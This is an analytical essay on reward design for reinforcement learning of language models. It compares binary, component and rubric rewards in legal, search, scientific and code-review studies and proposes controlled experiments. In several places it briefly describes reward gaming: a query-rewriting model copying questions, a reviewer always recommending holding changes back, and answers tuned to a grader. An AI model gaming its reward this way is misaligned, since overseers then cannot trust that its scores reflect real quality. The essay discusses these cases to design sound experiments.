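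Kang and colleagues added the parts of their method to a three-billion-parameter model one at a time. Adding rewards for consistency and for completing all four steps raised F1 from 0.900 to 0.919 for articles and from 0.875 to 0.908 for charges. The sentence score rose from 0.466 to 0.501, on a scale where a prediction 10% away from the true term scores 0.74.

The paper calls its starting point an "outcome-only reward", but this appears to be a weighted sum of separate scores for format, articles, charge and sentence. If so, the experiment tests whether it helps to reward connections between components that the grader already scores separately, and doesn't compare component scores with a binary reward.

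The reasoning improved as well, according to GPT-5.2, which rated 500 explanations without being told about the four steps. The average rating out of 5 was 3.14 after fine-tuning alone, 3.36 with the outcome reward and 3.90 with the full method. Three legal experts also preferred the full method to fine-tuning alone, but they didn't rate the version trained with the outcome reward.

Assigning credit more finely than by step improved the results only slightly. The full method, which uses the consistency scores to adjust how strongly each of the four steps is reinforced, reached a sentence score of 0.536. Adjusting each sentence of the text separately raised this to 0.540, and adjusting each token raised it to 0.544 but took about two and a half times as much compute to train.

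*LegalEvolver* (2026) likewise sums scores for articles, charges and prison terms in its outcome reward. When the researchers removed a rubric score for the model's search queries, performance fell by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

Controlled evidence for legal work is limited. These comparisons all use Chinese cases and relatively small models, and only Chen and colleagues clearly start from a binary outcome. None of the comparisons trains a model to write the kind of memo a lawyer would give a client.

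### When lawyers disagree about the application

The application is the hardest part of a memo to grade. Lawyers can check whether a statute exists, but they often disagree about whether a set of facts satisfies it. In Chen and colleagues' study, three legal experts rated the sentencing factors, and their scores correlated at only 0.64.

Graders show similar disagreement when they score whole answers. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, meaning that 58% of the variation in grades reflected differences between the essays. If the professors' errors were independent, averaging three professors' grades would raise the reliability to 3 × 0.58 / (1 + 2 × 0.58) = 0.81.

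A marking scheme can reduce disagreement between graders. In a German mock exam that Nagl describes, the spread between their marks fell from 5.25 to 2.94 points, on a scale of 0 to 18, when they had a scheme. Lawyers have written many such schemes to test language models. *GreekBarBench* (2025) scores facts, cited articles and analysis separately, and *PLawBench* (2026) scores the conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) checks whether an answer addresses each issue and reaches the right conclusion on it.

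Good schemes are expensive to write. The experts who wrote a reference answer and criteria for *LexRubric* (2026) each received $44 to $74 per task. According to Nagl, each PLawBench task took about three expert hours, so at that rate 1,000 training tasks would take about 3,000 hours to write.

A rubric can be useful without producing separate scores. Nagl reports that GPT-5's grades for 205 US law exams followed the professors' grades more closely when it had their rubrics. Asking it to score each part of the rubric separately brought no further improvement. This matches what Gunjal and colleagues found in medicine.

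More graders and better schemes can't settle disagreements in which both sides have a good argument. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exams in which the examiners split over how to grade answers in cases the regulations didn't cover. Of 26 language models, 22 gave scores at or near the majority's, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. A model trained with such a grader would lose reward every time it took the minority view, however well it argued.

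Nagl's solution is to credit the argument rather than the result. For the application, a grader could check whether the memo addresses every requirement of the rule, uses the relevant facts and answers the strongest objection. Two memos with opposite conclusions could then both earn full marks. These checks still take judgment, so the application score will probably be noisier than the citation score. Normalizing each score separately, as GDPO does, could make this worse by giving a score that varies mostly by chance as much influence as a reliable one.

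Another option is to compare whole memos. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to evaluate model-written answers of three intended quality levels for 30 legal tasks. The lawyers' rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used rubrics.

Pairwise comparison suits GRPO's group-based advantages, although comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgments. But Yang and colleagues created the three levels by prompting, and Nagl points out that this made the answers better or worse in every respect at once. In a training group, one memo may state the rule better while another applies it better, and lawyers may find such memos much harder to rank.

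## What evidence would support or refute the claim

A run in which component scores beat a binary reward fits the claim that the reward must match the output, but it also fits the weaker claim that component scores sometimes help. Only the strong claim makes all of these predictions:

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The binary reward falls further behind as the number of components grows. | The gap stays the same or shrinks as components are added. |
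| The gap remains with larger groups and a separate reward for valid format. | Either change brings the binary run level with the component run. |
| The gap also appears on measures that neither reward used in training. | The component run leads only on its own component scores. |

A small experiment can miss a real gap, so failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two runs perform equally well. Before training, researchers should decide how large a gap would matter. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* set this margin in advance, usually at 2 percentage points, and then tested whether the difference lay within it.

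### More components or rarer success

Testing the first prediction requires care because adding components also makes perfect outputs rarer. If a model initially gets each component right 80% of the time, regardless of how many there are, a growing gap might show only that the model learns slowly when successes are rare.

A second series of runs can separate the two explanations. Here the researchers raise the accuracy on each component as they add components, so that the chance of a perfect output stays at 30%. The table shows how much stronger each component's training signal is with partial credit than with an all-or-nothing reward. The figures come from the earlier formulas for independent components, with GRPO's division by the standard deviation included, and are for very large groups.

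| Components | Each component right 80% of the time | Perfect output 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

If rare success is the whole problem, the gap should grow in the first series but barely change between 5 and 20 components in the second. If the number of components matters in itself, the gap should grow in both. With one component the two rewards are identical, so a gap there would suggest chance or a fault in the training program.

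### A task with adjustable parts

A suitable task is to extract a list of fields from a document such as an invoice. Researchers can ask for 1, 5, 10 or 20 fields and check each against the true value. They can keep the fields independent or make some depend on others, as an invoice's total depends on the tax rate.

Researchers can set the starting success rate by fine-tuning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) taught some copies of a model to write a particular film quote and others to avoid it, then trained the copies with a reward for the complete quote. The copies that already knew the quote learned quickly, and those that never wrote it learned nothing. Among unmodified models, one that started at about 3.5% succeeded after some 40 steps without progress, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% failed.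 A group of eight attempts would contain a success about 25% of the time for the first model and 4% for the second.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model something it almost never does at first. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients (2026)* proves that, in the worst case, training with only outcome rewards may take exponentially many gradings to improve much on the starting model. Both results support the claim only where success is very rare, so the experiment should include starting success rates well above and well below 1%.

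### Rewards that differ in one respect

The experiment should compare five rewards on the same task:

| Reward | Measurement | Possible values | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | One judgment of the whole output | Two | All |
| All-or-nothing | Separate marks, multiplied | Two | All |
| Overall rating | One judgment of the whole output | Several | All |
| Partial credit | Separate marks, averaged | Several | All |
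| Placed credit | Separate marks | Two per component | Each component's own |

Comparing the overall verdict with the all-or-nothing reward would show whether separate marks help when the reward has only two values. The grader must be a model for this comparison, because two error-free programs would give identical rewards. Comparing the overall rating with partial credit would show whether separate marks help when the reward can take more values. The all-or-nothing reward and partial credit differ only in how they combine the marks. Partial credit and placed credit differ only in where they place the credit, provided that both runs normalize each score separately.

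Placed credit should have a smaller advantage over partial credit when some fields depend on others, because it never penalizes a mistake in one field, such as a wrong tax rate, for the error it causes in another, such as the total.

### Controls and what they rule out

The SEVA experiment lacked a control with a binary reward and a separate format reward. This control would test whether component scores help only by teaching the model to produce valid output. All other runs should include the same format reward.

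Another control is to grade the outputs normally, then shuffle the scores among the outputs in each group. The rewards vary exactly as much as before, but they no longer indicate which outputs are better. If training on the shuffled scores improves the model as much as training on the real ones, any benefit from the component scores does not come from identifying better outputs.

Clay and colleagues cite research in which random rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models, the family that SEVA's verifier comes from. They argue that random rewards mostly reinforce a model's most probable answers, because the model writes those most often. This can help on a narrow set of problems that the model usually gets right, but random rewards on a broad mix of prompts make the model worse. A component run therefore has to beat both the shuffled run and the untrained model.

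Shuffling scores among the components of a single output tests whether it matters which component gets which score, because the total stays the same while the scores go to the wrong tokens. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* includes a similar check for reasoning steps. The part of the update that only step scores can produce had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with an independent estimate of the best direction (1 is a perfect match), compared with −0.01 when the scores were shuffled.

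Giving each reward the same grading budget prevents one from doing better just because it used more grading. With ten components, each right 80% of the time, an all-or-nothing grader that stops at the first error needs about 4.5 checks per output instead of 10, so the all-or-nothing run could grade about 2.2 times as many outputs. For an overall rating, the grader could rate each output several times and average the results.

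Which reward performs better can depend on whether the comparison uses equal numbers of updates or equal numbers of tokens. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, one reward scored each reasoning step by sampling several ways to finish the solution, and this sampling used 91% of all generated tokens. After the same number of updates, this reward led outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points. With the same number of tokens, outcome-only GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and led by 14.3 points. Grading components rarely takes that much compute, so this result doesn't show that component scores would lose.

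Each reward also needs its own learning rate. In the same study, doubling the learning rate for outcome-only GRPO raised one model's accuracy by 1.9 points, enough to match a competing method that had seemed better. Yuan and colleagues chose their training settings in a small trial, apparently with the component reward, and then used them unchanged for the binary reward.

Repeated runs with different random seeds show whether a gap is larger than chance variation in training. AnchorCredit's improvement in weight error, for example, shrank by more than half when Li and colleagues averaged results over three seeds. The confidence intervals in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* imply that the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 4 points with 80% probability takes about 4 pairs of runs,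 while detecting 2 points takes about 7 pairs and 1 point about 20.

Finally, people who don't know which reward produced an output should judge it as a whole, without the rubric. This tests whether the output is better or only scores better with the training grader.

### Process and outcome rewards in a small model

Three studies from 2026 cover parts of this design. In July, Palandye and colleagues compared step and outcome rewards in a model with half a billion parameters, using groups of five. Besides the two pure rewards, they tried mixtures:

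| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Accuracy mostly rose with the weight on steps, as the claim predicts, but it was 4.5 points lower with a small weight than with none. The test had 1,319 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain that drop. Chance variation in training could explain it, because Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once.

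The step reward compares the model's calculations with those in a reference solution. The last calculation usually produces the final answer, so the step reward probably gives some credit for the outcome too. The test problems take between 2 and 11 steps. Comparing the gap on short and long problems would have tested the first prediction without more training, but the paper gives accuracy only for all the problems together.

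### Expert rubrics for search queries

In October, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) compared increasingly detailed rewards in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite questions as search queries, using GRPO with groups of eight. A grader model scored meaning, names, precision and form, using a rubric based on expert judgments of about 100 rewrites. The table shows how often the top three search results included the answer.

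| Method | Informative groups | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | not applicable | 71.9% |
| Rewriting without reinforcement learning | not applicable | 67.9% |
| Binary reward | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Reward in steps, based on search results | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Continuous reward, based on search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Continuous reward with expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

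The binary reward barely improved on rewriting without reinforcement learning, a stall like the one in the SEVA experiment, but rare success probably wasn't the cause. Bansal and colleagues report that all eight rewrites failed in 18% of groups under the binary reward. If that figure and the 6.5% describe the same groups, all eight rewrites succeeded in about 75%. In that case, harder questions might have made the binary reward more informative.

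Having more informative groups also didn't guarantee a useful model. The continuous reward without the rubric had six times as many as the binary reward, but its model's rewrites did no better than the original questions. The model may have learned to copy the questions, since part of its reward depended on keeping their words. Adding the rubric raised the share of informative groups by only about 3 points, yet it produced the only improvement over not rewriting. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* similarly reports that training on prompts of intermediate difficulty raised the share of informative groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but raised accuracy in only some of those settings.

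The comparison with the binary reward is seriously flawed because the training program replaced uninformative groups with new ones only for the continuous rewards. Bansal and colleagues left replacement off for the binary reward because it would have hidden the stall they wanted to show. The accuracy gap could therefore come from the replacement as well as the reward. A fair comparison would use replacement for both and count the extra outputs it generates.

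As an independent check, two models that took no part in training and didn't see the rubric rated the answers produced from the search results. Both gave higher ratings when training had included the rubric, but neither rated answers from the binary run. The cross-check between search depths used one training run per setting, and a search query is a single line, so the study can't test whether the gap grows with the number of parts.

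### Rubrics from scientific documents

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about scientific and technical documents. Each question had a rubric with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The grader had the relevant passage, but the model answered without it. On new questions, the average rubric score was 26.1% before training, 41.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 71.7% after GRPO with 32 answers per group.

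The same grader gave the training rewards and the test scores, so the rise could partly reflect the model learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. Four outside tests give better evidence. Accuracy rose by 0.9 and 2.8 points on two mathematics tests and by 8.7 and 8.1 points on two versions of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But the original model scored 25.2% and 24.2% on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would give, so some of the gain may come from learning to give a usable answer.

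Bhattarai and colleagues argue that separate marks are better than a single overall rating because independent grading errors average out. With ten equally weighted criteria, averaging divides the error variance by ten. Averaging ten independent overall ratings would reduce random error by the same factor, so testing this argument requires the equal-budget control. They didn't train with a binary reward or an overall rating, and they ran GRPO only once. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each part of the method.

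None of the three studies shuffled the scores, equalized the grading budget or combined a binary reward with a format reward.

### A test for code review

For code review, researchers could plant 1, 3 or 10 faults in each of half the program changes and leave the other half clean. One training run would give a binary reward for a correct recommendation and valid format. Without the clean changes, a model could earn this reward every time by always recommending that the change be held back. A second run would use the F1 score of the findings as the reward, and a third would use a single verdict on the whole review from the same grader. The third run is a harder test of the claim than the first because its reward also depends on the findings.

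The final test should use real code changes with bugs that people have verified. Programmers who don't know which reward trained each model would check every finding that doesn't match a verified bug, since some may be real bugs that nobody had noticed. The outcomes are the share of bugs caught and the number of false alarms per change. Each model should rank its findings so that researchers can compare how many bugs the models catch at the same number of false alarms.

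Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of defects caught takes roughly 1,500 defects, or 500 code changes with three defects each. The claim would be refuted for code review if the model trained on the single verdict matched the model trained on F1 within the chosen margin, including on changes with ten defects.

### A test for clinical reasoning

The clinical test could follow the design of *MedCaseAgent (2026)*, which trains a model to write rare-disease case reports. Its reward has six components, including evidence, format and coverage of the patient's facts. The researchers repeated GRPO from the same fine-tuned model with three other sets of reward weights, keeping the data, training budget, sampling and evaluation fixed. The clinical test would keep these fixed too, but change the type of reward.

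Each run would use the same format reward along with one of four others: a binary reward for the correct diagnosis, a weighted sum of component scores, the same sum with a safety gate, or one overall rating by a grader that sees the rubric. If the gated sum makes answers safer but the plain sum doesn't, the benefit comes from the aggregation rule, not from component scoring alone.

Clinicians from several specialties would then judge the answers without knowing which reward produced them. They would mainly judge whether following the answer could seriously harm the patient, including through something it leaves out, but also whether it says enough to act on. Detecting a fall in dangerous answers from 10% to 5% takes about 430 cases per reward. Even 300 answers with no dangerous ones would show only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

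If the claim is true, the models trained on component scores will give fewer dangerous answers than those trained on the diagnosis or the overall rating. It would count against the claim if the models trained on the overall rating gave equally safe and useful answers.

### A test for legal analysis

The legal test needs pairs of questions in which a small change to the facts exposes unsound reasoning, as a higher price on the label did for the watch. A model trained only on conclusions may do well on familiar questions but fail when a changed fact requires different reasoning. If it does as well on the changed versions as models trained on component scores, the case for scoring the reasoning separately is much weaker.

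One run would reward a correct conclusion in a valid format. A second would mark the four parts against a reference memo, a third would mark each part given the parts before it, and a fourth would use one overall verdict. Every run would have the same gate against invented authorities, so a difference in citations couldn't explain the result.

Practising lawyers would compare pairs of memos on the same question, without knowing which reward trained each model, and choose the memo they would rather use for a client. They would also record how long they took to correct the memo they chose. About 190 independent comparisons are enough to detect a 60% to 40% preference. Several lawyers should judge each pair, and the researchers should report results separately for questions where the lawyers consider both conclusions defensible.
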